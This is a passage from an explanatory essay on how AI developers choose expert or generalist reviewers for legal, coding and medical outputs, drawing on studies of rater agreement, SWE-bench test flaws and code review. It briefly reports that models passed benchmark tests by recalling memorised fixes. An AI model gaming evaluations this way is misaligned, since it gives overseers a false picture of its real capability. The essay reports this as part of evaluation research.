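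The levels also differed in length. Someone who always chose the longer draft would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the attorneys did. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced lower-level drafts with new versions longer than the excellent ones. Twelve attorneys then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

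If being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it, length changed the excellent draft's win rate by (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 percentage points. At equal lengths, the excellent draft would have won about 57% of the time, not much better than the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of drafts, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer draft can cover more of the relevant law. Still, the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 can't be taken to measure how much better comparisons capture legal quality.

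Attorneys with the most experience matched the intended order least often in their comparisons:

| Years of experience | Attorneys | Higher level chosen in comparisons | Higher level ahead on rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

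Some of these groups are tiny, so a few individuals could account for much of the pattern. The senior attorneys may have been less impressed by length, cared about qualities that the six settings left out, or judged less carefully. It is hard to tell which, because the "correct" order came from an instruction to a language model, and nobody had established that the drafts meant to be excellent contained better law.

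The constructed levels have other limitations. All six qualities rose together, whereas a real draft may be thorough but imprecise. A longer draft also has more room for mistakes. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it awarded excellent drafts more points than the others but also deducted more for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. The deductions cancelled out the gains. If those faults were real, the deductions were correct, but they still counted in the test as a failure to recognise quality.

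Despite these problems, the experiment shows that the same experts can produce very different rankings depending on how a developer asks for their judgement, so the method of asking can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. A comparison may be enough to train a reward model, but before releasing a legal assistant, a developer also needs to know whether a draft missed a filing deadline, which a rubric can record. The developer could ask attorneys to compare two drafts first and then list the faults in each, so that the rubric doesn't restrict what they look for.

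### Document review with and without legal training

Neither of these studies included reviewers without legal training, but older research on document review in lawsuits did. In American litigation, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and finding them may require reading thousands of emails and memos. *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) describes an experiment in which four law students and four library science students did this work. Each judged 100 documents for each of four requests, using files from tobacco litigation and emails from the energy company Enron. The main results first appeared in *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery* (2010).

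Both groups identified 65% of the relevant documents. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the irrelevant ones and the library students 82%, so overall the law students judged about 77% of documents correctly and the library students about 73%. Individual results varied far more. One law student identified only 26% of the relevant documents, the lowest rate, and another, working on a different request, identified 88%, the highest.

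All eight students had the same written guidelines, which probably made up for some of the library students' lack of training. For a request about Enron's accounting, the guidelines listed key terms. Participants said these terms helped them judge many documents correctly even when they didn't fully understand them.

Eight students are too few to rule out a larger benefit from legal training, and none of them was an experienced litigator. Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss (2007), in *University of Washington (UW) at Legal TREC Interactive 2007*, also studied law students and library science students. Wang quotes their conclusion that legal training "may not be all that critical" for writing search queries but is critical for assessing relevance in a legal proceeding. Their study was qualitative, so it doesn't provide an accuracy figure for comparison. The two conclusions may also concern different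 tasks. Deciding whether a memo mentions cigarette advertising in shops mostly takes careful reading, but deciding whether it would help to prove a claim takes legal knowledge.

The reference answers in Wang's experiment came from the Legal Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its first-round reviewers included law students, lawyers and professional review firms. Participating teams could appeal a judgement to the senior lawyer who was the authority on that request. The senior lawyers reversed about 79% of the appealed judgements in 2008 and 91% in 2009. Teams presumably appealed where they expected to win, so these figures don't show that most judgements were wrong.

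Other checks also found considerable disagreement. In 2008, TREC reviewers judged 236 documents that earlier reviewers had assessed, and agreed with them about 69% of the time. They agreed on only 66 of the 116 documents that the earlier reviewers had called relevant. Wang also describes a study in which two teams of professional legal reviewers assessed 5,000 documents from a government investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI. The teams agreed on 70% of them.

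The library students' 73% accuracy is therefore in the same range as the agreement between legally trained reviewers. The students might do better on ordinary documents, because a senior lawyer had reversed the first judgement on about a quarter of Wang's sample, and all eight students were less accurate on those documents.

Wang suggests that people without much legal expertise could do this kind of review, especially with clear guidelines and a senior lawyer to consult. An AI developer could similarly have lawyers define what reviewers should look for and decide disputed cases. This would work best when reviewers are checking whether a document or answer contains something the lawyer has described. It would be riskier for the traffic ticket, where the reviewer had to realise that the question named the wrong law.

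## Programming: tests, hired programmers and project maintainers

Code differs from medical or legal advice because a machine can do part of the checking. Programmers write *tests*, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one, and a developer can run them on thousands of AI-written answers with little effort. But tests only cover cases that somebody thought of. Code can pass them all and still let an attacker in, duplicate something the project already has, or be too tangled to change safely later.

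Judging a code change takes both general programming skill and knowledge of the project. A skilled programmer can spot a loop that stops one step early in almost any program, but only someone who knows the project will notice that a new function ignores its conventions or that three other files rely on the old behaviour. The project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, have most of this knowledge. A programmer with twenty years' experience can be a matched expert on the Python language but a generalist on the project under review.

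### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an *issue*, which describes a bug or a missing feature, with the *pull request*, or proposed code change, that resolved it. The AI system gets the issue and the old code, and writes its own change, or *patch*. The benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. Some failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The rest passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.

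METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with maintainers' judgement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nobody told them which patches came from an AI.

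The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the tests alone implied, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment may overstate how many AI patches are good. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patches are good, and that maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would accept about 33 patches, and dividing by 0.68 would raise that to 49, which is 9 more than the true number. In other ways the comparison favours the human patches. Programmers had usually revised them after feedback, while the models had one attempt, and a maintainer might have recognised a change that was already in the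 project.

Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, mainly because they didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. A capable outsider might have caught many of the patches that didn't resolve the issue, but project standards are harder to judge from outside. METR didn't give the same patches to programmers from outside the projects, so the study shows that maintainers catch problems that tests miss, but not how much more they catch than a hired programmer would.

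Maintainers may also differ in strictness. The gap between test scores and acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library with two maintainers in the study, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool with one. That difference could come from the projects or the maintainers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may well do better.

### How hired programmers screened the tests

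Tests can also be too strict and reject good patches. One SWE-bench task required a warning message with exactly the right wording, although the issue didn't ask for a warning. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks for such problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. They were "not necessarily prior experts" in the projects, but had time to get to know each one.

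Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how unfairly the tests treated valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

Letting one objection decide was sensible because the developers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for the developers' ratings of the issues and 0.41 for their ratings of the tests. The rule still lets flaws through. If each developer independently notices half of the serious flaws, all three will miss one in eight.

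OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, since the other 362 tasks were not audited. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had accepted every original fix. Their acceptance is good evidence that the fix was sound, but it doesn't show that its tests would pass a different, equally good fix.

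OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for this reason and because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fixes for some of the tasks. The two problems make each other worse, because a model can pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it correctly recalled when the project had introduced an option that the tests required but the issue didn't mention.

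### Why the screening missed so many flaws

The screeners could have missed these flaws because they didn't know the projects, because OpenAI didn't ask about them, or because they had too little time. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* make it possible to check what the company asked for:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | In the 2024 instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | Yes, with examples |
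| Tests check features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | Yes |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | Varies |
| Tests accept incomplete fixes | No separate figure | Only under "other issues" |

The instructions can't easily explain why screeners missed the most common flaw. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch fails if it uses another one. The instructions warned screeners about tests that rely on a new function name. A lack of project knowledge is also unlikely to explain the miss, because any Python programmer could compare the name in the tests with the text of the issue.

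The same is true of a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request listed three issues as fixed. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Matching each test to its issue might take some mathematics, but screeners had instructions to open the pull request, where they could see the list.

Limited time is a more plausible cause. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the screening took about 2,265 hours, which comes to about 27 minutes for each developer's review of a task. In that time, the developer had to read the issue, the fix, the tests and the relevant code, and explain the ratings in writing. Some screeners may also have noticed a flaw but judged it minor. A rating of 1 meant that the tests might miss "some unusual solutions", and tasks with that rating could stay in the benchmark.

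The auditors also had advantages besides any extra time. At least twice as many of them reviewed each task, and they knew that a strong model had repeatedly failed it, which is a reason to suspect the tests. OpenAI didn't report how long the auditors took, so it's impossible to say how much each advantage contributed.

The clearest gap in the instructions concerns weak tests, which accept bad solutions. Screeners answered questions about whether the tests would reject a good solution, but they could report tests that would accept a bad one only under "other issues". The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests, because it selected tasks that o3 often failed. METR's maintainers did find signs of weak tests, in patches that passed the tests without resolving the issue.

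OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each of these, forming their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. This time weak tests had their own category, and the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. When AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision, the figure was 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

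Some evidence suggests that project knowledge matters for less obvious flaws. Oliva and colleagues repeated the 2024 screening on 840 tasks from a different collection. The seven reviewers all had research experience in software engineering and at least three years as professional developers. Two reviewers rated each task, usually in 20 to 40 minutes, after spending up to two hours getting to know a new project. Their weekly alpha never reached 0.67, the study's minimum for reliability. They agreed most about the tests in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length. They agreed least, at about the level of chance, in a week when they worked on SQLGlot, an unfamiliar tool for translating database queries.

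Oliva and colleagues conclude that this work needs people who actively contribute to each project. But they didn't recruit contributors to test this, and their reviewers reported burnout, which may have lowered agreement in later weeks. Maintainers can disagree too. In METR's study, they rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

### Finding bugs with and without an AI critic

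In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested how well hired programmers find faults in code when they have plenty of time. The reviewers were contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and look things up.

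Other contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the faults would be known in advance. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The researchers then compared the contractors' written reviews with those of ChatGPT and of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to criticise code. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, people who compared the reviews preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' 63% of the time.

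McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they had missed so much. They thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments, followed by missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. A better match between reviewer and code would therefore have helped, but probably less than a more thorough search. They also thought that some people could beat the models, but their contractors were typical of the ones OpenAI used.

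The models raised more false alarms than the contractors, reporting both bugs that didn't exist and trivial details. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews found more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticism.

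Another test shows how many reported problems a developer might have to sort through. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who checked the answer with the help of the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, so about three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating. In a separate check without criticism, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% and 6% aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

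The critic made no significant difference when contractors, who couldn't run the code, had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The code in the main experiment was short and didn't belong to a larger project, so the results apply to general knowledge of programming and libraries, not a maintainer's knowledge of a project.

AI reviewers have improved since 2024, but may still lack that context. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a Claude model found all five textbook bugs, such as a search loop that ended at the wrong point, in every run. Four AI tools also looked for five bugs that took knowledge of the subject area to recognize. Without a specification of what the code should do, their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. Five bugs are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests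 that a human reviewer now adds most by knowing what the code is supposed to do.

### Experience and AI-written code

Maintainers seem to spend much of their effort supplying this context. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions in pull requests from AI agents gave guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining how it works. Reviewing AI code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

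People often leave much of the reviewing of AI agents' code to other AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests within the same projects. Among requests with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8% of those by AI agents, compared with 25% of those by human authors. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so the real amount of human checking is probably higher.

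*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research finding that developers associate good reviews with expertise and familiarity with the code. But experience doesn't remove every bias. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior programmer had written it. This bias did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers. Learning that the author had used AI had no such effect.

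In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real security vulnerabilities. They then said that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the supposedly human patch. The experiment measured preferences rather than whether people chose the safer patch, so it can't show whether professionals are better at finding security flaws.

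### Experiments on who gets the review

Software companies also have to decide which of their own programmers should review each change, and some have tested this on a scale that AI developers rarely match. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, ran three randomised experiments at Meta, where the author of a change selects reviewers with help from an automatic list of suggestions:

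| What Meta tested | Size | Main effect | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system for suggesting reviewers | 82,000 changes | One of the top three suggestions took part in 73% of reviews, up from 59% | No significant change |
| Moving less busy reviewers up the list | 28,000 authors | Recent workload of the top suggestion fell by 18% | No significant change |
| Naming one person when the author had chosen only a team | 12,500 authors | A named person was responsible | 11.6% shorter |

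The old system in the first experiment often suggested people who had once edited the code but had since moved to other projects. The new one relied mostly on how much time someone had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been assigned, and much less on whether they had worked on the files. These factors predict who will do a review, but that person may not be the one who would do it best.

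In the second experiment, programmers submitting changes overruled the system when it ranked an available but unsuitable person first. They picked the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30%, and looked further down the list for someone with more experience. An AI developer whose routing system assigns work automatically wouldn't have this safeguard.

In the third experiment, Meta assigned one of the top three suggested reviewers at random for half of the code authors, because when a whole team is responsible for a review, each member may expect someone else to do it. Reviews finished sooner, and people spent about as long looking at each change as before. The experiment compared this with naming nobody, so the benefit may come from making one person responsible rather than from choosing that person at random. Always naming the top suggestion might have worked as well, although random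 assignment spreads the work.

None of the three experiments measured how many bugs reached users. Time spent looking at a change can reveal a reviewer who approves it without reading, but not one who reads it carefully and misses the fault.

*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) is a non-randomised study of the quality of 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. Some developers had asked a particular person for a review, and others had asked a group, where any member could take the job. The researchers counted *regressions*, changes that break something that used to work. After accounting for factors such as the size of the change, they found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower with a group request. That would reduce a 26% risk, about the average for all the changes, to roughly 20%. Reviews took about the same time either way.

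The number of reviewers can't explain the difference, because both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer from a group may be better suited to a change than the person its author would choose. The changes that authors send to groups may also differ in ways the analysis didn't capture.

If volunteers do review better, Meta's lottery could make reviews worse, because naming one person may discourage a better-informed colleague from stepping in. A developer could reduce that risk by letting qualified reviewers claim an item first and drawing a name only if nobody does.

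## When experts disagree, and when they are wrong together

Even if a specialist reviews every item, the developer must decide what to do when a second specialist gives the opposite verdict. One of them may have read carelessly. But if the rubric is vague, or the two have different and equally defensible ideas of a good answer, more careful reading won't resolve the disagreement. Specialists can also agree and be wrong, because people with the same training, instructions or source of advice can make the same mistake.

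### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists judge 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis or ADHD. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. Then each of them, working alone, scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors:

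| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

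By a common convention an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fell well short of that.

A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists' scores were far apart. If four good models write responses of similar quality, even small differences between raters will make up most of the variation. Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a response lay from their average. The distance was 0.60 points for the two most disputed kinds of response, those that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. It was 0.46 points for the least disputed kind, responses to people with ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 lie 0.44 points from their average, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 lie 0.67 points from theirs, so the psychiatrists typically differed by a point or two whatever the subject. The extra disagreement about suicide was statistically significant but small,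 at 0.14 points. Even a small difference can matter, though, if it determines whether a response to a suicidal person counts as acceptable.

The strangest pattern was in the scores for "boundaries", or how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In an interview, C explained that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few did. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

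Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for this factor as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A fixed difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. The squared difference is always 4. If we pair scores at random from all the scores, about half the pairs match, so the expected disagreement is only about 2 and alpha is about 1 − 4/2, or −1, even though the raters never ranked any two responses in opposite orders. Similarly, C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A scored 4, but C gave a 2 to almost as many responses overall (92%).

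### Three outlooks, with one psychiatrist for each

The researchers identified three clinical outlooks from the interviews. A asked mainly whether a response could hurt someone. A's scores were the highest, averaging 4.19, because a harmless response generally passed even if it offered little help. B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the response would lead the person to seek help. A safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and didn't try again. C, who averaged 3.64, emphasised culture and circumstances, because the AI can't know how isolated users are or whom they could turn to, and advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

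All three outlooks are reasonable, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects principle rather than error. The evidence is suggestive, but only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so we can't separate the outlook's effect from that person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their views after scoring, and people can find good reasons for a habit once asked about it. The researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical approaches and patients, so the study shows that qualified experts can disagree this much, but not how much three randomly chosen psychiatrists would.

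It is also unclear how dangerous C thought the responses were. The study describes its scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but interprets C's average of nearly 4.8 for likelihood of harm to mean that C saw the most danger. If 5 also meant best on that scale, C considered the responses safer than the other two did.

A developer could resolve part of the dispute about boundaries by stating in the rubric whether a response needs an explicit disclaimer. The psychiatrists might still disagree with the rule, but they would probably agree about whether a response contained the disclaimer. Adding factors to the rubric may help less. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the two questions mostly measured one overall impression of risk.

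Averaging the scores would hide the dispute. Jafari and colleagues object that an average represents no psychiatrist's actual judgement, which is true of individual scores, since a 4 and a 2 average to a 3 that neither person gave. But when the developer ranks responses by their averages, a rater who gives nearly every response the same score has little influence. C's standard would affect the ranking only through the 28 responses to which C didn't give a 2. The rest of the ranking would follow A and B, although the developer might believe it reflected all three views.

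A larger panel would make the averages more repeatable. The usual formula for the ICC of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

For boundaries, this gives 0.22 with three psychiatrists and 0.49 with ten. But the result would depend on the panel's mix of people like A and people like C, and the developer can't find out what the right mix is by recruiting more of them.

### 186 physicians and yes-or-no questions

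*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives a different account of where disagreement comes from, based on a much larger dataset of 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for OpenAI's medical benchmark. In each case, physicians, usually two, separately decided whether one AI answer met one criterion, such as asking for information it needed. They disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

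Some of the physicians' agreement comes from the high pass rate. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Correcting for this gives an alpha of about 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. That is higher than the psychiatrists' 0.15 for all their ratings together, but still low.

Few of the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study were consistently strict or lenient. The individual physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8% and everything else for 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer that replaced its strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore barely reduce disagreement.

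The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, some of which met a criterion that others didn't. A rough calculation can separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two people disagree, so here it is about 0.11, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness, roughly 60% of the variation comes from physicians who disagree about the particular case. About 22% probably comes from real differences between answers, beyond those due to the criterion.

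Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that could explain or predict the disputes. They detected no effect of physicians working in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence against matching because the dataset doesn't give the physicians' specialties. The researchers had a language model assign each conversation to a specialty, then guessed each physician's own specialty from the conversations that person had graded most often. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the guessed specialty. Guesses this rough could easily hide a real benefit. The researchers also tested whether specialists agreed more, not whether they were right more often.

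Missing information had a clearer effect. Another group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations as uncertain, either because the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, or because medicine had no settled answer. Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance to about 39%. Unsettled medical questions made no difference. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes must have had some other cause.

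If a test question about lisinopril doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, two physicians grading the chatbot's answer may imagine different patients. Each grade may be correct for the patient that physician had in mind, and averaging them would produce a score that fits neither patient. The developer could add the missing facts to the question, or ask the physicians to judge whether the chatbot should have asked for them.

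### Why the two panels differed

The form of the question probably explains much of the contrast. A physician who decides whether an answer recommends emergency care has only two choices, while a psychiatrist who rates empathy from 1 to 5 has to decide what a 3 means. A strict psychiatrist can score every response lower than a lenient one does and still rank them in the same order. The benchmark's criteria also settled many policy questions in advance. If one criterion had been whether the response said it came from an AI, A and C would have had little to disagree about.

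The panels also differed. In the psychiatrists' study, three reviewers each judged everything, which makes individual habits easy to see, and the researchers had chosen them to be different from one another. Most of the 186 physicians had similar overall pass rates. But both groups judged text about people they had never met, without the medical history or body language a clinician would normally use.

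When raters differ in general strictness, as the psychiatrists did, the developer can subtract each rater's average score before combining the scores, or ask for comparisons instead of scores. It should first check whether the strict rater is applying a standard that the others overlooked, because subtracting the average would remove the effect of that standard too. When disagreement depends on the case, as it did among the physicians, the developer needs more people to judge each case. If the physicians' alpha is 0.36, the same formula gives 0.53 for the average of two physicians and 0.74 for the average of five. Under the earlier averaging formula, adding physicians reduces only the part of the error that they don't share.

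### Texts that divide everyone

If experts disagree mainly about borderline items, people with less training might have trouble with the same ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how four groups judged texts from two political science studies. One task was to decide whether a United Nations speech presented climate change as a security threat, and the other was to decide whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy. The groups were five specialists with doctorates (two for the speeches and three for the loans), three trained coders, crowd workers, and 13 language models. The trained coders were the three researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political science. All four groups used the same written instructions.

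For each study, the researchers chose the ten texts on which the language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. These are the rates at which two members of the same group gave the same verdict:

| Group | Clear texts | Disputed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Trained coders | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The language models' agreement had to fall on the disputed texts, because a text counted as disputed when the models disagreed on it. The fall for specialists is more informative. Their 60% is little better than chance on a question with two options. The specialists' figures come from only four pairs, each judging ten texts of each kind, but they suggest that a specialist's background didn't help much when the instructions could be read two ways.

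Crowd workers disagreed even about the clear texts, where they matched the specialists only 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained coders. So careful readers with general training in the field could replace specialists on most of the clear texts, but crowd workers couldn't. On the disputed texts, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the specialists did, perhaps because they relied on the same superficial clues.

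Clearer instructions improved agreement in at least one case. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote another task's instructions with more explicit rules about what to include, alpha among the three trained coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same three people had written the new rules and already judged the texts once, so new coders might improve less. Even so, a developer whose experts disagree should probably revise the instructions before paying for more experts.

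The researchers suggest using disagreement between language models to find the texts that people should review. This could save a lot of expert time, but it may not work everywhere. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would dispute from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, the best of these predictors ranked the disputed one higher only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't test disagreement between language models, which might do better but would still miss any case in which all the models made the same mistake.

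### Near-experts and deep experts

Experts in the same broad field can also look for different things. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using long reports that AI research tools had written to answer computer science questions. They hired five people with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science. In one experiment, the four computer scientists served as "near-experts", each judging reports on five existing questions within or near their expertise. In the other, all five people served as "deep experts". Each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers.

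An LLM judge's overall preferences matched the near-experts' 65.0% of the time and the deep experts' 57.3% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can imitate a general researcher in the field but not someone with deep knowledge of the topic. This is plausible, because only someone who knows the literature well will notice that a report omits an important paper. But there were just 60 comparisons in one experiment and 75 in the other, so a difference of eight points could easily arise by chance. The experiments also used different questions, and one of the research tools was different. The model's judgments of whether passages were relevant matched the deep experts' more often than the near-experts'.

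In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed reviewers cases where the LLM judge disagreed with them about relevance, together with its reasons. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answers in 15% to 17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often said that both answers were defensible. If a developer lets near-experts see the LLM judge's verdict, their agreement with it may therefore be partly deference.

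In a separate experiment, with randomly assigned questions, two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. Many of their disagreements were mild. The researchers counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, and giving half credit in those cases raised agreement to 82.9%. The experts also had different priorities. One mostly preferred the more relevant and complete reports, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. The law professors' judgements varied in a similar way, and they agreed more about policy questions than about hypothetical cases.

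### Wrong answers that passed expert review

Errors that experts share are harder to notice than disagreements, because nobody objects. Experts can approve the same wrong answer because of the procedure they follow, because they are attending to something else, or because their training has led them to overlook the same things. Whether a generalist would do better depends on the cause.

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent test of AI knowledge with 2,500 public questions, most of them written by academics and other specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the test's chemistry and biology answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, and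 released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

The original reviewers were experts, but the organisers didn't require them to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A reviewer could follow this rule and still approve a false answer. A second or third reviewer would probably have approved it too, since the same rule applied to everyone.

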